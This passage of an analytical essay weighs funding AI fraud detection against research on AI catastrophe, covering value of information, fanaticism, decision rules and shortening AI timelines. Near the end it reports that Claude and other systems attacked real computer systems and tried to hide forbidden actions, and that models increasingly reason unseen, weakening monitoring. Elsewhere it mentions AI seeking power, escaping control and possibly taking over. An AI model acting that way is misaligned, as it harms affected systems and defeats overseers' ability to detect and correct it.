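Real studies can be wrong. Suppose a study reports whether *q* is high or low and is right 80% of the time. If it reported "low", there would still be a 20% chance that *q* is 20%, and agenda B would still average 12,240 DALYs, more than A. The foundation would fund B whatever the result, so the study would be worth nothing. A study that is right 90% of the time is worth 1,865 DALYs, because after a "low" result B averages only 6,270 and the foundation switches to A. Jackson and colleagues call this value the *expected value of sample information* and recommend a study only if it exceeds the study's cost.

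The Forecasting Research Institute measures how far the answer to a question would move people's beliefs, whereas health economists ask whether it would change a decision. To show how informative its better questions were, the institute described a worried participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and would move to 6.2% after one answer or 29.7% after the other. Although the shift could be large, both figures are above the 3.3% needed to justify agenda B, so this person would fund B either way. The institute's matching sceptic starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%. The higher figure is just enough to justify B, and the sceptic gives it a one-in-five chance, so the answer is worth about 22 DALYs.

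Evidence of this kind is also hard to find. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) drew 75 questions about signs of danger from AI from interviews with 24 experts and forecasters. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how each answer would change their probability of extinction by 2100. The most informative question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, provided 6.3% as much information as knowing for certain whether extinction would happen. A question about AI systems taking basic rights or assets from large numbers of people scored 3.6%, and one about developers having to shut down an AI that sought power scored 1.6%. Popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.3% or less.

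Eight forecasters are too few to trust the order, but the top of the list is discouraging for a funder because, by the time AI has killed many people, some of the catastrophe that agenda B was meant to prevent may already have happened. In the institute's earlier project, another highly informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. This may be because trusted peers would have seen good evidence before changing their minds, but a funder can't commission such a change.

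Health ministries use value of information in easier conditions, because trials can measure most of what they need to know. Woods, Schmitt and colleagues (2020), in *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research*, provide a spreadsheet that requires three judgements: how uncertain the outcome of a proposed study is, how that uncertainty affects the benefits and costs of health programmes, and what health the money would otherwise have bought. *Concomitant health benefits package design and research prioritisation* applies similar reasoning to Malawi, where a study has value if it improves the country's choice of which treatments to fund.

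Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applied the method to global catastrophes. His model compares tracking and deflecting asteroids, at $7.5 billion, with stockpiling a year's food for everyone, at $1.8 trillion. He measures how much each dollar reduces the probability of catastrophe, which avoids putting a price on lives. If the model includes only asteroids and comets, deflection is about 20 times as cost-effective as food. If it also includes nuclear war, where stockpiled food would also help, food is about two and a half times as cost-effective. Perfect information is worth $400 million in the narrower model and $2 billion in the wider one.

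Barrett calls the model notional, and his probabilities for nuclear war are rough assumptions. The foundation has the same problem because it can calculate the value of studying *q* only if it first decides how likely each value of *q* is. People who disagree about *q* will usually disagree about those probabilities too.

### Objections to expected value

All these calculations multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, which gives the *expected value*. *Absolutist AI* (2023) summarises the usual defence of this approach, which is that anyone whose choices satisfy a few plausible axioms will behave as if maximising an expected value. People who violate an axiom can adopt a policy that is certain to leave them worse off by their own standards. *Absolutist AI* replies that someone who refuses to break a duty to get a better result hasn't done worse by their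 own standards, because keeping the duty was one of those standards. A foundation that believes it owes help to existing victims first could therefore fund agenda A at any value of *q* without being irrational.

A common objection is that tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes dominate the result. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes Nick Bostrom's estimate that future civilisation might support 10⁵² human lives. He gave that figure only a 1% chance of being right, and still concluded that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point was worth far more than saving a billion people. (By his own numbers the cut is worth 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times more than he claimed.) On this reasoning, anyone who favours agenda B can always rank it above agenda A by describing a worse catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with an economic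 model. In its model, a benevolent planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove the long-run risk of extinction even when that risk looks almost negligible, especially if the planner is patient and expects AI to bring fast growth.

Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) defines it as giving too much weight to a theory's stakes and too little to its probability, and shows that choosing by the median avoids the problem completely. If the foundation thinks there is a 60% chance that agenda B averts 300 DALYs and a 40% chance that it averts 60,000, the median is 300 and the foundation chooses agenda A. But the median would still be 300 if agenda B had a 40% chance of saving everyone on Earth. The rule avoids fanaticism by ignoring how much good the less likely outcome would do, which seems too extreme when that outcome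 has a 40% chance.

*Exceeding Expectations* proposes a milder rule, *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Considered alone, neither of the foundation's agendas dominates the other, because agenda A is much more likely to avert at least one DALY and agenda B is more likely to avert at least a million. But funders are very unsure how good or bad the world will be regardless of what they fund. *Exceeding Expectations* argues that with enough of this background uncertainty, many options with a higher expected value do dominate, while options that rely on extremely small probabilities still don't. The foundation would then have to follow expected value in ordinary cases but could decline Bostrom's bet.

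There is also a more practical answer in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, which argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more prevention than governments pay for, even if future generations don't count. DALYs leave out future generations too, so a worried funder can prefer agenda B without counting 10⁵² future lives.

A second criticism is about weak evidence. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that donors shouldn't take expected-value estimates literally even when they are unbiased. A donor who picks the highest of many rough estimates will often pick one that is high by mistake. The remedy is to move each estimate towards what is typical for such projects, and further when the evidence for it is weaker.

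For example, suppose $10 million research grants typically avert 1,000 DALYs, and two-thirds of them avert between 100 and 10,000. The estimate for agenda A comes from counted victims and is usually wrong by a factor of about two. The estimate for B, with *q* at 20%, is usually wrong by a factor of 100. On a logarithmic scale, the adjustment is:

adjusted estimate = *k* × original estimate + (1 − *k*) × typical value

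Here *k* is the variance between grants divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. It is 0.9 for agenda A and 0.2 for agenda B. The estimate for A falls from 10,000 to about 7,900 DALYs and the estimate for B falls from 60,000 to about 2,300, so A moves ahead of B.

But these adjusted figures are medians. The true value of B is still so uncertain that its mean, which is what expected value requires, is about 18,900 DALYs, compared with 10,400 for A. Agenda B wins again. The adjustment is sound, but its effect depends on how common extremely successful grants are, and on what counts as a similar project. Nobody has a record of past grants against AI catastrophes. (Karnofsky himself went on to help run Open Philanthropy, which has spent heavily on AI risk.)

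The philosophers James Lenman (2000) and Hilary Greaves (2016) discuss a deeper difficulty known as *cluelessness*. The long-run effects of any action may be far larger than its immediate ones, and nobody can predict them. Greaves thinks that purely random effects cancel out, since they are as likely to be good as bad. She worries about cases where there are serious reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them.

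Agenda B, research on controlling AI agents, might make them safer, or it might give companies the confidence to deploy dangerous ones sooner. If there is a 60% chance that it cuts *q* by 1% and a 40% chance that it raises *q* by 1%, the average cut is 0.2%, and agenda B averts 12,000 DALYs when *q* is 20%. If the chances are 55% and 45%, it averts 6,000 and does worse than A, but hardly anyone could defend choosing 60% over 55% or the reverse.

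This doesn't show that the foundation should fund agenda A, because better fraud detection could also have large long-run effects, for instance by making people trust AI systems more than they should. If those effects are as unpredictable as B's, A's figure of 10,000 DALYs is incomplete too. The foundation could decide to count only effects within, say, 20 years, but that would be a choice about which effects matter, which the evidence wouldn't settle.

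### Rules that need no agreed probability

Other rules try to avoid choosing a single probability. The table shows how the foundation would split its $10 million under each rule. It still uses 0.1% and 20% as the two possible values of *q*, and a 1% cut. Results rise in proportion to spending in every row except the last.

| Rule | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, both values of *q* equally likely | $0 | $10 million |
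| Best worst case, counting harm averted | $10 million | $0 |
| At least half of the best possible result in each case | $4.85–6 million | $4–5.15 million |
| Smallest maximum regret | $1.6 million | $8.4 million |
| Equal shares for two worldviews | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected value with diminishing returns | $1 million | $9 million |

The most cautious approach is to choose the option with the best worst case. Agenda A would avert at least 10,000 DALYs and agenda B at least 300, so this rule favors A. But the foundation could instead apply the rule to the harm that remains. That harm is greatest when *q* is 20%, whichever agenda it funds, and B would then leave 50,000 fewer DALYs than A. The rule now favors B, although the agendas haven't changed.

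Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision making* for problems such as water supply and climate policy. Analysts test each option in many simulated futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it until it performs acceptably in most of them. The foundation might call a result acceptable if it achieves at least half of what the best choice would have. Agenda A alone fails when *q* is 20%, because it averts 10,000 DALYs when 60,000 were possible, and agenda B alone fails when *q* is 0.1%. Any split that gives A between $4.85 million and $6 million is acceptable in both cases.

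Agenda A would meet a different standard, such as averting at least 5,000 DALYs in every case, if it received the whole budget. The choice of standard is therefore a value judgement about which failures the foundation is willing to accept. The result also depends on which futures the analysts include. If they left out 20% as absurd, agenda A would easily be the better choice.

*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1951, compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight.

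| | Regret if *q* = 0.1% | Regret if *q* = 20% | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund only A | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Fund only B | 9,700 | 0 | 9,700 |

If the foundation has to fund only one agenda, it should fund B. If it can split the money, giving $1.6 million to A reduces the maximum regret to about 8,100 DALYs. (This is also the highest value that perfect information about *q* can have, because both calculations look for the point at which the possible mistakes are equally costly.)

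The rule doesn't use probabilities, so the foundation would fund B even if it were 99% sure that *q* was 0.1%. Whoever proposes the most extreme case therefore has a great deal of influence over the decision. Suppose someone adds the possibility that *q* is 20% and the research raises it by 1%. Agenda B would then cause 60,000 DALYs of harm, and the regret from funding it would be 70,000. That is more than A's maximum of 50,000, so the foundation should now fund A. A funder using this rule still has to make a judgement about probability when deciding which scenarios are plausible enough to include.

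Another approach is to divide the money between *worldviews*, meaning broad sets of beliefs about facts and values. Open Philanthropy adopted a version of this in 2016. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord described the *parliamentary approach* in 2021. Each moral theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to how plausible the decision maker finds it, and the delegates bargain and vote. A theory with a 1% chance of being right gets 1% of the delegates however high the stakes would be if it were true, which limits fanaticism.

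With equal shares, the foundation averts 5,150 DALYs if *q* is 0.1% and 35,000 if it is 20%, an average of 20,075. That is about 10,000 fewer than if it had funded only agenda B, which is a large loss to accept for treating the two views equally. Bargaining can reduce the loss. Suppose a third project, on monitoring AI agents, would avert 7,000 DALYs if *q* is 0.1% and 45,000 if it is 20%, because it would catch both fraud and attempts to escape control. Both sides would prefer it to the equal split, so a parliament would choose it. Agenda B would still have the higher expected value, at 30,150 DALYs compared with 26,000.

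Separate budgets make more sense for disagreements about values than about facts. If two people disagree only about *q*, the foundation can average their estimates. If they disagree about whether the unborn count, or whether a humiliating false arrest is worse than a month of illness, they have no common unit in which to average their views. Someone also has to decide which worldviews get a share. If people concerned about fraud, discrimination and working conditions count as three worldviews and people concerned about loss of control count as one, equal shares would give present harms three-quarters of the money.

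The most common reason to split a budget is diminishing returns, which affect the choice between agendas just as they do the choice between diseases. When the two values of *q* are equally likely, the foundation should give agenda A $1 million if the harm averted rises with the square root of spending, and $2.5 million if each doubling of spending averts the same additional amount of harm. No study has measured the curve for either field.

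A small funder may have little reason to split its budget between agendas, because returns diminish with total spending, not just its own. If other funders already spend $1 billion on fraud detection, the small funder's first dollar there achieves about as much as its ten-millionth. It should then put everything into the agenda with the higher marginal value and leave the overall balance to funders as a group.

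The value of one project can also depend on the others. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argued in 2015 that removing one threat, such as asteroids or climate change, reduces background risk. On their account, society should then be somewhat less willing to pay to remove the next threat. Scoring agenda B by itself therefore ignores how its value depends on the number of other disasters people still face.

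### When the research pays off

Agenda B helps only if its results arrive before the catastrophe would. Forecasts of when AI will do most AI research have shortened sharply in 2026. In April, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly and felt somewhat more confident in them (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

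That confidence lasted less than three months. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even their most aggressive August model, the chance of such a speedup by November was below 4%. They now expect that AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

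Others draw similar conclusions from the same evidence. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its report. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, but also mentions many sceptics. METR's estimate is imprecise, as METR would not be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

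An example shows how much such forecasts can matter. Suppose *q* is 20% and agenda B comes in two versions. The quick version takes 18 months and cuts *q* by 1%. The slow version takes five years and cuts *q* by 5%. Neither version helps if dangerous AI arrives before it is finished.

| Chance that the danger is more than 18 months away | Chance that it is more than five years away | Quick version averts | Slow version averts |
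|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 54,000 | 180,000 |
| 50% | 8% | 30,000 | 24,000 |

The shorter forecast favours quick work but reduces the value of both versions. A closer danger makes research against it more valuable only if the shorter forecast also raises *q*, or if the research can still finish in time. If no research could finish in time, the foundation would do better to fund agenda A, or something other than research, such as the pause in AI development that Lifland and colleagues recommend. Rapid change may hurt agenda A too, because a fraud detector that works on this year's cloned voices may not work on next year's.

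When the deadline is short, waiting for better information also loses a lot of value. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* gives an example from drug regulation, in which two more years of research would save 435.5 years of healthy life by making a decision about a new treatment more reliable. The delay would lose 127.4 of those years, leaving a net gain of 308.1. In the foundation's case, suppose a perfect study of *q* takes a year, and a year's delay would reduce agenda B's value by a quarter. Studying first would avert 27,500 DALYs on average, and funding B immediately would avert 30,150. Waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces B's value by less than about 16%.

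Some laboratories have already shifted towards research that could improve safety sooner. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. The team now puts more into research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and others, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

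Lindsey's reasons concern present problems as much as forecasts. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. So the same tools may help with both present and speculative harms.

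There is still a good case for long-term research. The shorter forecast above gives an 8% chance of having more than five years, and the slow version would be the better choice if that chance were at least 10%. The forecasts changed too much between August and November for a difference that small to be meaningful. Governments or companies might also slow AI development, which would give slow research time to finish. Quick tools may stop working on more capable systems, as is starting to happen with the written reasoning that Lindsey discusses. Someone has to work on what replaces them, and Anthropic's team is continuing some basic science alongside its quicker projects.
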